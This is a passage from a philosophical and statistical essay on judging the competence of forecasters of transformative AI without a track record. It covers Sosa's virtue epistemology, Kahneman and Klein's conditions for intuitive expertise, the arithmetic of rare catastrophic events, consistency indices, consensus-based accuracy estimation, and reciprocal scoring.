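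The forecaster with 100 questions shows why the benefits might shrink. She would be right 70% of the time if she answered everything. Suppose she correctly identifies 80% of the questions she is good at and 80% of those she isn't, and answers only the ones she thinks she is good at. She will then answer 40 questions she is good at and 10 she isn't, and can expect to get 41 of the 50 right, or 82%. If she checked her sorting and raised its accuracy to 90%, her expected success rate would rise to 86%. Further checking could not raise it above 90%, her rate on the questions she is good at.

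However, these gains depend on her sorting the questions better than chance. If she sorted at random, she would give up half the questions and still be right only 70% of the time. If she sorted just 40% of each kind correctly, perhaps because she felt most confident about the subjects she understood least, her success rate would fall to 66%.

Buhr and colleagues aren't satisfied with Sosa's reply, because it lets the chain of assessments end with one that the person hasn't assessed. Sosa could defend this by treating self-assessment as a basic competence, like the ability to bend a finger, which people can exercise without knowing they have it. But Buhr and colleagues argue that self-assessment is too complicated for that. To assess a skill, a person has to remember how she did when she used it before, so Swampman, an imaginary being who comes into existence with normal human faculties but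 no memories, couldn't assess his own skills.

They propose adding the ability to check whether one's beliefs fit together. A forecaster might notice, for example, that her date for transformative AI requires more chips than she expects factories to make by then. They think this would satisfy philosophers who want people to be able to justify their beliefs from the inside, but not a sceptic. Checking this way would help her find mistakes, but a forecaster whose beliefs all fit together may still be wrong about most of them.

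### Using a faculty to vouch for itself

People use their eyes to find out whether their eyes are reliable, and Sosa told Marshall that there is nothing wrong with this. Scientists discovered the optic nerve and the rods and cones of the retina partly by looking, and their discoveries explain why looking is a good way to learn about the world. Sosa argues that some circularity of this kind is unavoidable, because a general explanation of how people know things has to cover the faculties people used to arrive at it. Nobody could vouch for all of their faculties without relying on any of them, and Sosa thinks it makes no sense to want something so obviously impossible.

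Sosa's two levels of knowledge make the circle less worrying. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that people can begin with beliefs their faculties give them without reflection, and use these to understand how the faculties work. That understanding then gives them a reason to trust the faculties reflectively. They don't need this reflective trust to begin, so they aren't assuming what they set out to support.

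Sosa's defence would let a forecaster use her sense of how technology develops to confirm that this sense is good only if there were no other way to check it. Learned skills can usually be checked in another way. Someone who can't taste the difference between two wines can still find out whether a wine taster can, by covering the labels. A hospital can compare a doctor's diagnoses with what surgeons later find. Both checks rely on perception, memory and arithmetic, which people have to trust anyway.

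People can also use their eyesight to catch its errors. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, but anyone who pulls it out can see that it's straight. So when what people see stays consistent, they have some evidence that their eyes are reliable. A forecaster who checks her predictions for 2060 only against her other predictions for 2060 can find contradictions, but she can't find out that she is consistently wrong. Sosa warns that people absorb superstitions and biases from their culture, and may keep them even after deep reflection. He thinks good intuitions differ from these in being reliable, and the forecaster can't establish that hers are reliable just by reflecting harder.

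The circle is unavoidable for eyesight, but experts can sometimes avoid it, even in fields where only experts can judge the work. For centuries only mathematicians could check a difficult proof. They could check it line by line, though, and a student who could never have found the proof might still have found a mistake in it. Other people can check some parts of a forecast of transformative AI in this way, such as the arithmetic and the figures for computing power, but not the forecaster's judgment of how quickly AI will change society. She can't vouch for that judgment by exercising it again, so she needs other evidence, such as how similar judgments of hers have turned out.

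## What outcome feedback does for a competence

Outcome feedback helps people acquire a competence, and it can also be evidence that they have one. Some philosophers even hold that a history of success is part of what a competence is.

Outcome feedback can serve one of these roles without the other. If a screen hides the target from an archer but not from a spectator, the spectator can find out how good the archer is, although the archer learns nothing from her shots.

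The sceptic's second premise, that nobody may attribute a competence without a record of success or an adequate substitute, is only about evidence. It could be true even if people can be competent without any history of success. But how people acquire competences still matters to the sceptic's argument, because if forecasters hardly ever became good without feedback, a lack of feedback would be a reason to doubt their competence.

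### A competent being with no past

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy, called Swampman, has working faculties but no past.

On Sosa's definition, Swampman can have competences as soon as he exists. If he looks at a tree in daylight, he recognises it as reliably as anyone else, and the definition sets no condition on how he acquired that ability. Sosa concludes from such cases that a competence "need not derive from any design", as Graham (2023) reports in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*. Buhr and colleagues accept that Sosa can credit Swampman with knowledge at the basic level, although Swampman has no past performances to remember and so couldn't yet assess his own skills.

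Swampman could soon start gathering evidence about those skills. Buhr and colleagues describe a second Swampman who comes into existence drunk and sees double. Wherever he sees two objects, he can hear and touch only one, so he works out that there is only one. His other senses have given him feedback on his eyesight without anyone telling him the answer.

### Views that require a history

A heart's purpose is to pump blood, even if disease leaves it unable to. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) explains this by what earlier hearts did. They pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and pass on the genes for hearts. The diseased heart's current abilities wouldn't explain its purpose, because it can't pump. Millikan accepts that an accidental double of a person would have a heart with no purpose, however well it pumped. She compares people who think otherwise to people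 who mistake fool's gold for gold.

Peter Graham applies this idea to beliefs. In an earlier paper, *Warrant, functions, history*, he argues that a belief is warranted, or roughly justified, when the process that formed it is working normally and has the function of reliably forming true beliefs. A process gets a function only through some kind of feedback, in which its benefits help explain why it persists. On this view, a process can have the function of forming true beliefs only if it, or something it came from, has succeeded in the past.

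The history that gives something a function needn't be long. A child who learns to tie his shoelaces by trial and error keeps the movements that worked, so those movements acquire a function within his lifetime. Swampman's heart pumps blood, which keeps him alive, and his living body then repairs his heart. Graham thinks Swampman's organs have no functions when he first appears but soon acquire them in this way. Graham has since come to prefer an account of functions based on this sort of self-maintenance, which requires neither natural selection nor learning.

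Graham also doubts that Swampman starts out with the same warrant as the man he copies. Swampman seems to remember a childhood he never had and to know the conclusions of arguments he never worked through. Graham's doubt is right about those beliefs, but they didn't come from any exercise of Swampman's faculties, so it doesn't show that he would lack the competence to recognise a tree a few seconds later. According to *Plantinga, Sosa, and the Swampman*, Alvin Plantinga, whose own theory of knowledge requires a design plan, replied to Sosa that Swampman may not be possible.

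Sosa's view seems better as an account of competence. Suppose two archers would each hit the target nine times in ten, one because she trained for years and the other because a freak accident rewired her brain. A captain who knew this would have no reason to prefer the first archer for tomorrow's match. If the captain knew only their histories, she would have a reason, but only because the training would be evidence of skill.

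Even if Graham is right, forecasters of transformative AI may have the history they need. He allows that an ability acquired without trial and error can take its function from the general capacity to learn, which has a long history of success. He also doesn't require anyone to find out how things turned out. A green beetle's colour has a function because birds overlook green beetles on green leaves, which helps the beetles survive whether or not they know it.

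But his account suggests that if a way of forecasting AI survives because bold predictions attract readers, its function may be to attract readers. It could then work as it is supposed to without producing accurate forecasts.

### How people acquire skilled judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The two had expected to disagree, since Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition is often right.

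Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but can learn little from it, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. By contrast, a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding obeys the laws of physics, but the firefighters have never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves.

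A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their decisions reliably improve their chances. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists, but only under certain conditions.

The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* compares weather forecasters with doctors, using figures from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain the next day, it rained almost 90% of the time, but only about 15% of the patients to whom doctors gave a 90% chance of having pneumonia had it. Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while a doctor who treats a cough as pneumonia may see the patient recover without ever learning what the illness was.

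We can't attribute the whole difference to feedback, because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than suspecting one wrongly, which might lead doctors to give high estimates. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia but were sensitive to which symptoms predicted it better. The doctors therefore had some ability to tell likelier cases from less likely ones, even though they were poorly calibrated.

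Comparing different tasks within one profession avoids some of these problems. Kahneman and Klein say that auditors who are expert at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They think expertise is usually uneven in this way, and that this makes people overconfident, because professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgments carry their confidence over to long-term ones.

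Experiments provide more direct evidence that people can learn to give better probabilities. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that as few as three training sessions improved people's calibration. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training, so people can evidently acquire some of this competence without such training.

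Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. They write that a valid intuition without any chance to learn could only be a lucky accident or magic. Swampman's valid intuitions would count as lucky accidents. But people can also reach the truth by reasoning from a theory that others have tested. Edmond Halley used Newton's laws and records of a comet's earlier appearances to predict that it would return around 1758, and he died sixteen years before it did. Forecasters of transformative AI have records of past technologies, but no theory as reliable as Newton's.

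### Which AI judgments meet the conditions

Judgments about AI differ in how well they meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions:

| Judgment | Is the environment regular? | Can people learn from outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems will be able to do next year | Fairly, while trends continue | Yes, within months |
| When transformative AI will arrive | Partly, but nobody knows how far | Very little, since it arrives at most once |
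| How likely an AI catastrophe is | Nobody knows | Hardly at all |
| What an untried policy would have done | Perhaps, if similar policies exist elsewhere | Not directly |

Kahneman and Klein would probably be more pessimistic about the long-range judgments. They say that there are almost no valid cues for forecasting political events over the long term. Their main evidence is Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They also argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

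People who make long-term political forecasts also get very little feedback, which could explain why they do badly just as the environment could, so this evidence doesn't show that the environment is to blame. Some long-range questions are easy, such as roughly how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in twenty years. The arrival of transformative AI depends partly on trends in computing power, which have been fairly regular, and partly on politics, which has been less regular.

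If there are no regularities to find, nobody can be competent at these forecasts, however much feedback they get. But if there are regularities and the outcomes take decades, some forecasters may already have learned enough from other sources to be competent.

When there are no strong cues, a simple formula often does better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63 of them, experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage of using weak cues consistently, but building one requires a set of similar cases, a clear measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change. A forecaster might have all of these when predicting next year's test scores, but she has none when predicting extinction.

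Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His feedback was quick and clear, but it gave him false evidence that he was an excellent judge.

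Forecasts about AI can affect their own outcomes too. A prediction of rapid progress may attract the investment that makes it come true. A warning about an accident may lead companies to prevent it, and then a good warning looks like a false alarm. Someone who learned from these outcomes without allowing for this effect would become too confident in predictions of rapid progress and too dismissive of warnings.

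### What a clean record shows about rare events

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. These were the median superforecaster's and the median expert's estimates for extinction in the 2022 tournament. An observer initially thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and wants to wait for outcomes until the odds favor one of them by 20 to 1.

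Each comparable case that passes without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027.

The number of cases she needs, *n*, is therefore given by

(0.9962 / 0.97)ⁿ = 20, so *n* = ln 20 / ln(0.9962 / 0.97) ≈ 112.

Each century supplies only one such case, so the observer would have to wait more than eleven thousand years. Counting each year as a separate case wouldn't help. The risk each forecaster estimates for a single year is about a hundred times smaller, so a quiet year barely changes the odds, and a hundred quiet years still multiply them by only 1.027.

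Ordinary questions are much more informative. If one forecaster gave 30% to each of four independent events, another gave 70%, and none of the four happened, the odds would be about 30 to 1 in favour of the first. For rare events, the number of cases needed depends mainly on the difference between the two probabilities. Forecasts of 0.038% and 0.3% differ by a factor of eight, but the observer would need about 1,140 cases to distinguish between them.

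The observer might also be unlucky, because even if 0.38% were exactly right, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 112 cases would be about one in three. A single catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by about 8 to 1, enough to cancel out the evidence from nearly eighty cases without one.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a hundred companies each release a powerful AI system and nothing terrible happens. If all of them rely on the same safety method, which either works or doesn't, the observer may have learned little more from the hundred releases than she would have from one.

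Related questions also make calibration harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, all of which will happen if a certain technique works and none of which will happen if it doesn't. She knows in advance that her forecasts will look badly calibrated, even if 10% is the right figure given her evidence. If she learned how the first event turned out before forecasting the second, she could correct all the others.

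Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who learn the outcome of every previous event before making each forecast always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable expect to be well calibrated on it only if they also regard the events as independent. Many questions about AI depend on the same few developments, so a forecaster who did badly on a batch of them may have been wrong about only one thing.

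A record with no catastrophes can still expose a large exaggeration. If one forecaster had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% in each of the past ten years and another had put it near zero, ten years without a catastrophe would favor the second by about a thousand to one. That record could rule out the first forecaster, but it would give a minister almost no help in deciding whether to believe 0.38% or 3%.

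### When nobody would be left to keep the record

A survey of retired bomb-disposal officers would show very little about how dangerous the work was, because it would leave out the officers who died doing it.

Records of human extinction have the same problem. Suppose historians discovered 112 past occasions when humanity had faced a risk of extinction comparable to the one from AI. Humanity must have survived all of them for the historians to exist. They would find 112 survivals whether the risk each time had been 0.38% or 3%, so they couldn't simply multiply the odds favoring the lower figure by 1.027 for each occasion. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival. For a single century the disagreement hardly matters, since survival could multiply the odds by at most 1.027.

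This problem doesn't affect disasters that leave plenty of survivors, such as an AI accident that kills a million people. It also doesn't affect some records of larger disasters. For example, astronomers can learn about asteroid impacts by counting craters on the Moon, where no impact would have killed the observers. But nobody knows of another civilisation whose experience with AI could serve the same purpose. Anyone who wants to attribute a competence for estimating the risk of extinction from AI therefore needs a substitute for a record of outcomes.

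## Measuring competence without an answer key

No answer key exists for a teacher's essay grades or a magistrate's sentences, but schools and courts still need to know whose judgment to trust. Researchers have developed ways to assess such people using only their answers. Some methods compare a person's answers with each other, and others compare them with other people's. The sceptic about AI forecasts accepts that an adequate substitute for a track record would be enough to attribute a competence, so it matters whether any of these methods provides such a substitute.

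### Asking the same question twice

A good judge gives different answers to different cases, and similar answers when the same case comes up again. In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined these two requirements in a single number, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, named partly after the statistician William Cochran.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Someone who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly consistent, and someone who draws numbers from a hat gives plenty of different answers. To get a high score on the index, a person has to do well on both:

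index = variance between cases ÷ variance across repeats of the same case.

Suppose four forecasters estimate the percentage chance of a serious accident in three imaginary scenarios involving AI. A few weeks later they do it again without looking up their earlier answers.

| Judge | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12 | 40, 44 | 80, 78 | 579.5 |
| B | 10, 40 | 20, 60 | 70, 30 | 0.46 |
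| C | 25, 27 | 55, 59 | 95, 93 | 579.5 |
| D | 90, 88 | 60, 56 | 20, 22 | 579.5 |

Judge A's average answers for the three scenarios are 11, 42 and 79, which average 44. To find the variance between scenarios, we square each average's distance from 44 and add the squares, which gives 1,089 + 4 + 1,225 = 2,318. We then multiply by two, because she answered each scenario twice, and divide by two, which is one less than the number of scenarios, so the result is still 2,318. For the variance across repeats, we halve the squared difference between each pair of answers, which gives 2, 8 and 2, and average the results to get 4. Her score is 2,318 / 4 = 579.5.

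The same calculation for Judge B gives 316.7 / 683.3, or about 0.46. Answers unrelated to the scenarios would typically score around 1, so there is no sign that B can tell the scenarios apart, although three scenarios are too few to be sure.

Judge C adds 15 points to each of A's answers and gets the same score as A, because adding a constant doesn't change how far apart the answers are. The index therefore can't detect a constant bias. It can't even detect a completely reversed ranking. Judge D subtracts each of A's answers from 100, so she rates A's safest scenario as the most dangerous, and she also scores 579.5.

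Weiss and Shanteau warned that someone can get a high score by consistently responding to an irrelevant feature of the cases. For example, a forecaster could score well by basing her probabilities on the length of each scenario's description. They therefore regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good judgment.

In 2009 Weiss and four other researchers tested the index on two tasks with known answers. In one, twenty students added or multiplied pairs of numbers that appeared on a screen for a few seconds, doing every problem twice. The researchers ranked the students by the index and by how close their answers were to the correct ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

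In the other task, twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, ignoring its direction. Even so, the golfers' ranks on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranks on accuracy. Comparing each golfer's distances with the group's average distances gave a higher correlation, 0.89.

These are respectable results for a method that uses no correct answers. But the students had learned arithmetic at school, and the golfers had seen where their putts went. Many of their mistakes were probably slips, which make people both less accurate and less consistent. A forecaster with a mistaken theory of how AI will develop could apply it without slips, and the index would not reveal her mistake.

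In a study of simulated air traffic control that Shanteau worked on, people's scores on the index kept improving with training long after the number of accidents had stopped falling. The index can therefore detect improvements that a count of rare accidents misses, a use that seems more relevant to catastrophes. However, the people who designed the training already knew what to teach, because decades of experience had shown air traffic controllers which habits keep planes apart.

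The index would also be difficult to use for forecasts of transformative AI. The researchers who tested it point out that people can do some tasks meaningfully only once. A forecaster who gives her probability of extinction twice in a month will probably remember her earlier answer. If she answers again five years later, the evidence will have changed and her answer should have changed too.

Hiding a few repeats among many similar cases makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. The doctors' two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points in 13% of the repeated cases. Researchers could also hide repeats among dozens of short AI scenarios that varied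 in details such as how widely companies had deployed a system and how well they had tested it.

A high score on such a test would be evidence that the forecaster has a stable disposition to respond to differences between scenarios. Sosa and Greco require this disposition, since nobody could reliably get such questions right without it. But they also require that it lead to the truth, and if Judge A's does, Judge D's does not.

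### Working out accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often individual doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the patients' true condition. William Batchelder and Kimball Romney developed a similar method in the 1980s for anthropologists who wanted to know which informants understood their own culture best. Both methods work because people who know the answers tend to agree with each other, while people who are guessing agree only by chance.

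Suppose two judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no, and their mistakes are independent, so that one judge is no likelier to be wrong on a question because the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that they agree is

*A* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

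This becomes simpler if we replace each accuracy with *d* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right:

2*A* − 1 = *d*₁*d*₂.

Two judges aren't enough to find either accuracy. If they agree 74% of the time, one might be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, or both might be right about 85% of the time. With a third judge we can work it out. Suppose Xavier and Yasmin agree on 74% of the questions, Xavier and Zoe on 66%, and Yasmin and Zoe on 62%. The products of their *d*s are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Xavier,

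*d*² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64, so *d* = 0.8.

Xavier is therefore right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for Yasmin and 0.4 for Zoe, so Yasmin is right 80% of the time and Zoe 70%. We calculated the accuracy of all three without knowing any of the correct answers.

Walter (2021) shows in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* that a similar "Rule of Three" applies to medical tests. Researchers can estimate a test's accuracy without knowing who is ill if they have at least three results for each patient. The results may come from different tests or from repeats of the same one.

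The calculation has a second solution, because the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. The three judges would agree exactly as often if Xavier were right 10% of the time, Yasmin 20% and Zoe 30%. To rule this out, we must assume they do better than guessing. That's a safe assumption about doctors reading X-rays, but whether anyone does better than guessing about transformative AI is part of what we are trying to find out.

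Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, tested the method on judges who lean towards one answer, which breaks the assumption that they are equally accurate on both. They used 1,200 simulated datasets and a set of real elbow X-rays, whose diagnoses were later taken from follow-up records. The method still gave accurate estimates provided that the judges were highly competent, so it is most trustworthy when the judges are already good.

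### When everyone makes the same mistake

The assumption that judges' mistakes are independent causes more trouble. Suppose Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe know nothing about the subject and take all their answers from the same report. Xavier reads carefully and reproduces its answer 90% of the time, Yasmin does so 80% of the time and Zoe 70%, and their slips are independent. They will agree with each other exactly as often as before, so the calculation will again give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But those figures now describe how faithfully they copy the report. Their true accuracies depend on how often the report itself is right:

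| Judge | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if the report is right 60% of the time | True accuracy if the report is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 90% | 58% | 42% |
| Yasmin | 80% | 56% | 44% |
| Zoe | 70% | 54% | 46% |

If the report is right only 40% of the time, the method ranks the judges in the wrong order, because Xavier is the most faithful to a source that is usually wrong.

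How much experts' errors depend on each other varies by subject. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed expert forecasts on questions that had since resolved, and found that each expert's accuracy depended modestly on the accuracy of the others. The dependence may be stronger among forecasters of transformative AI, since many of them read the same papers and extrapolate from the same trends. But Cooke needed outcomes to measure it, and there are hardly any for long-range AI forecasts.

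Political scientists have the same problem when they measure democracy. In *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) studied how more than a thousand experts rated countries on freedom from political killings. Models that estimated each expert's reliability did better than simple averages when experts varied in reliability. But they point out that experts who make similar and consistent errors will reliably agree. They recommend choosing experts who are unlikely to be biased, or whose biases differ, and admit that this is hard to do and to check.

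Agreement can sometimes reveal that people share a source. Four judges form six pairs but have only four accuracies, so researchers can check whether one set of accuracies fits every pair. If two judges rely on one newsletter and two on another, those who share a newsletter will agree too often to fit. That would reveal two camps, but not which is right. If all four rely equally on the same newsletter, their answers will fit perfectly, as Xavier's, Yasmin's and Zoe's did.

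Batchelder and Romney's original problem was easier in this respect. An anthropologist who wants to know which foods a village considers unlucky will usually get a good answer by asking the villagers and looking for agreement, because she wants to know their shared opinion. But agreement among forecasters doesn't determine when transformative AI will arrive. For questions like this, the method measures a disposition to be right only if the truth is the main reason that people agree.

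### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters of catastrophe also lack an incentive to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024, updated 2025), a review, gives the example of a manager who wants to know how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If he promises to pay an adviser for accuracy after the quarter ends, she should report a zero chance, because she won't be paid if the firm fails. A prize for accurate forecasts of extinction would have the same flaw.

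Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organisers divide people with good forecasting records into separate groups, ask everyone the same question, and pay each person by how close her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best way to predict their answer is to work out the truth herself. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends the method for questions about extinction, and the 2022 tournament used it.

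Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Each person forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100, but awarded the prizes in different ways. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, whose median forecasts served as the target for reciprocal scoring. The errors below are in standard deviations from the average error of the group whose prizes were random, so a lower number is better:

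| What won a prize | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Being close to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Luck in a random draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Being close to the outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 |

Judged by the middle value of each forecast, people trying to match the superforecasters did about as well as people trying to match the outcomes, and both groups did better than people whose prizes depended on luck. When the researchers scored the whole range of values each person gave, the people trying to match the outcomes did slightly better than those trying to match the superforecasters, with a median error of −0.61 against −0.51.

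Lehmann objects that the participants in this experiment were predicting a panel of experts, not a group that was also predicting them. They may have trusted the experts to know more than they did. The superforecasters were trying to match the real outcomes, so outcomes still indirectly influenced the forecasts. If two groups predict each other's forecasts about extinction, neither group's forecasts are checked against outcomes.

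Karger and colleagues' other study did use two teams, each with about a dozen excellent forecasters. In August 2020 they predicted how many Americans would die of Covid that year under each of thirteen policies, such as a federal mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams hadn't communicated, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

Nobody can check most of those answers, because the United States never adopted most of the policies in the form the researchers described. But the forecasters also predicted total deaths if policy didn't change. Their median forecasts were 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. These errors show that a careful group working under reciprocal scoring can be badly wrong, but they don't discredit its ranking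 of policies, since forecasters can misjudge the total and still identify which policy would save the most lives. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings would do little, but gave only weak support to stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for things other than finding the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. If the others are going to say zero, anyone who does the work and answers 500 million loses the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always work hard, and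 that hard work leads everyone to the same answer. But they might agree because they all use the same flawed model, and they would still win the prize.

Karger and colleagues' mathematical model makes a similar assumption. Each forecaster receives a piece of evidence about the true number, *θ*, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. A forecaster who wants both to be accurate and to match the others should then report what her own evidence suggests. If everyone's evidence were too high by the same amount, *b*, and nobody realised it, they would all still report what their evidence suggested. Their forecasts would centre on *θ* + *b*, and nobody would lose any prize money.

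Forecasters also have a reason to withhold what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she wins only if her partner types the same word. An engineer who has seen dangerous behaviour in an unreleased AI system has the same reason to leave it out of her forecast if the other group hasn't heard of it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams might therefore help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it is a company secret.

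Most of the Covid forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the nineteen who completed a survey afterwards, twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their answers had differed only slightly from their beliefs. Other people have been less honest under similar schemes. Lehmann describes an experiment in which players who earned more by matching each other quickly learned to coordinate on false reports, while players paid a fixed fee were more truthful. But telling the truth took no effort in that game, so a fixed fee may work less well for difficult forecasts.

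More recent evidence is encouraging, though still limited. Lehmann reports a 2025 study in which Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring, a close relative of reciprocal scoring that rewards people for being close to a combination of others' forecasts. Proxy scoring produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than simply asking for forecasts, and it worked about as well as the Brier score. But Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using any of them yet. He discusses only one study that set out to test such a method for long-term forecasting. It did not use long-term questions, and its participants did worse than random guessing.

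### Whether peer scores pick out good forecasters

A reward can make people try harder without showing which of them are competent. To use reciprocal or proxy scores in place of a track record, we need to know whether the people whose judgments are closest to their peers' judgments are also closest to the truth.

Proxy scores predict forecasters' accuracy to some extent. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a study in which 175 people forecast eleven events in politics, economics and public health. The correlation between people's proxy scores and their accuracy was 0.66 on the same questions, and 0.44 when the researchers used proxy scores on some questions to predict accuracy on others. In another study, researchers compared pairs of forecasters using their proxy scores on thirty questions. The forecaster with the better score was more accurate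 on new questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* also reports that researchers can identify talented forecasters before any of the questions resolve by measuring how similar people's forecasts are to their peers'.

Peer scores can be more informative than outcomes. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 60%. If the event happens, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score, so scoring on a single outcome ranks the two wrongly 30% of the time. If a crowd's average forecast is 33%, comparing each forecaster with the crowd always ranks the better forecaster higher. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* shows in simulations that peer scores can be more informative than outcomes when the crowd is good enough, and reports that they measured skill more efficiently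 in a study of 894 people.

However, if the crowd's average is 60%, comparing people with the crowd will always favour the worse forecaster. Researchers can check how good crowds are on short-run questions by waiting for the outcomes, but crowds disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. In the 2022 tournament, someone who matched the median expert would have scored perfectly against the experts and poorly against the superforecasters. We would already have to know which group was more competent to decide which to use as the standard.

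In Sosa's terms, a good reciprocal score is evidence of a competence to hit the other group's median. An archer who always hits the same spot as her teammates has a skill, but she hits the bull's-eye only if they do. Greco would likewise say that she has an ability to hit the bull's-eye relative to an environment in which her teammates shoot well. Short-run questions often provide such an environment, but it is much harder to tell whether questions about extinction do.

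### Why inconsistency counts for more than consistency

Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.3% and on Thursday, having learned nothing new, that it is 3%. At least one of her answers is wrong by a factor of more than three, and we can know this even if nobody ever finds out the right figure.

The same is true of errors on the Brier score's scale. If someone gives the probabilities *x* and *y* to the same event, and the right probability is *p*, the average of her two squared errors is

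½[(*x* − *p*)² + (*y* − *p*)²] = ((*x* − *y*)/2)² + ((*x* + *y*)/2 − *p*)².

The first term on the right depends only on how far apart her answers are, so we can calculate it without knowing *p*. Averaged over the three scenarios, it is 0.034 for Judge B and 0.0002 for Judge A. The second term can't be negative, so B's average squared error must be at least 0.034. But a small first term doesn't limit the second, which includes the errors from C's constant bias and D's reversed answers and can't be calculated without *p*. Measuring consistency can therefore show that a judge is inaccurate, but not that she is accurate.

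If two forecasters with the same evidence give different probabilities, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. They could also agree and both be wrong.

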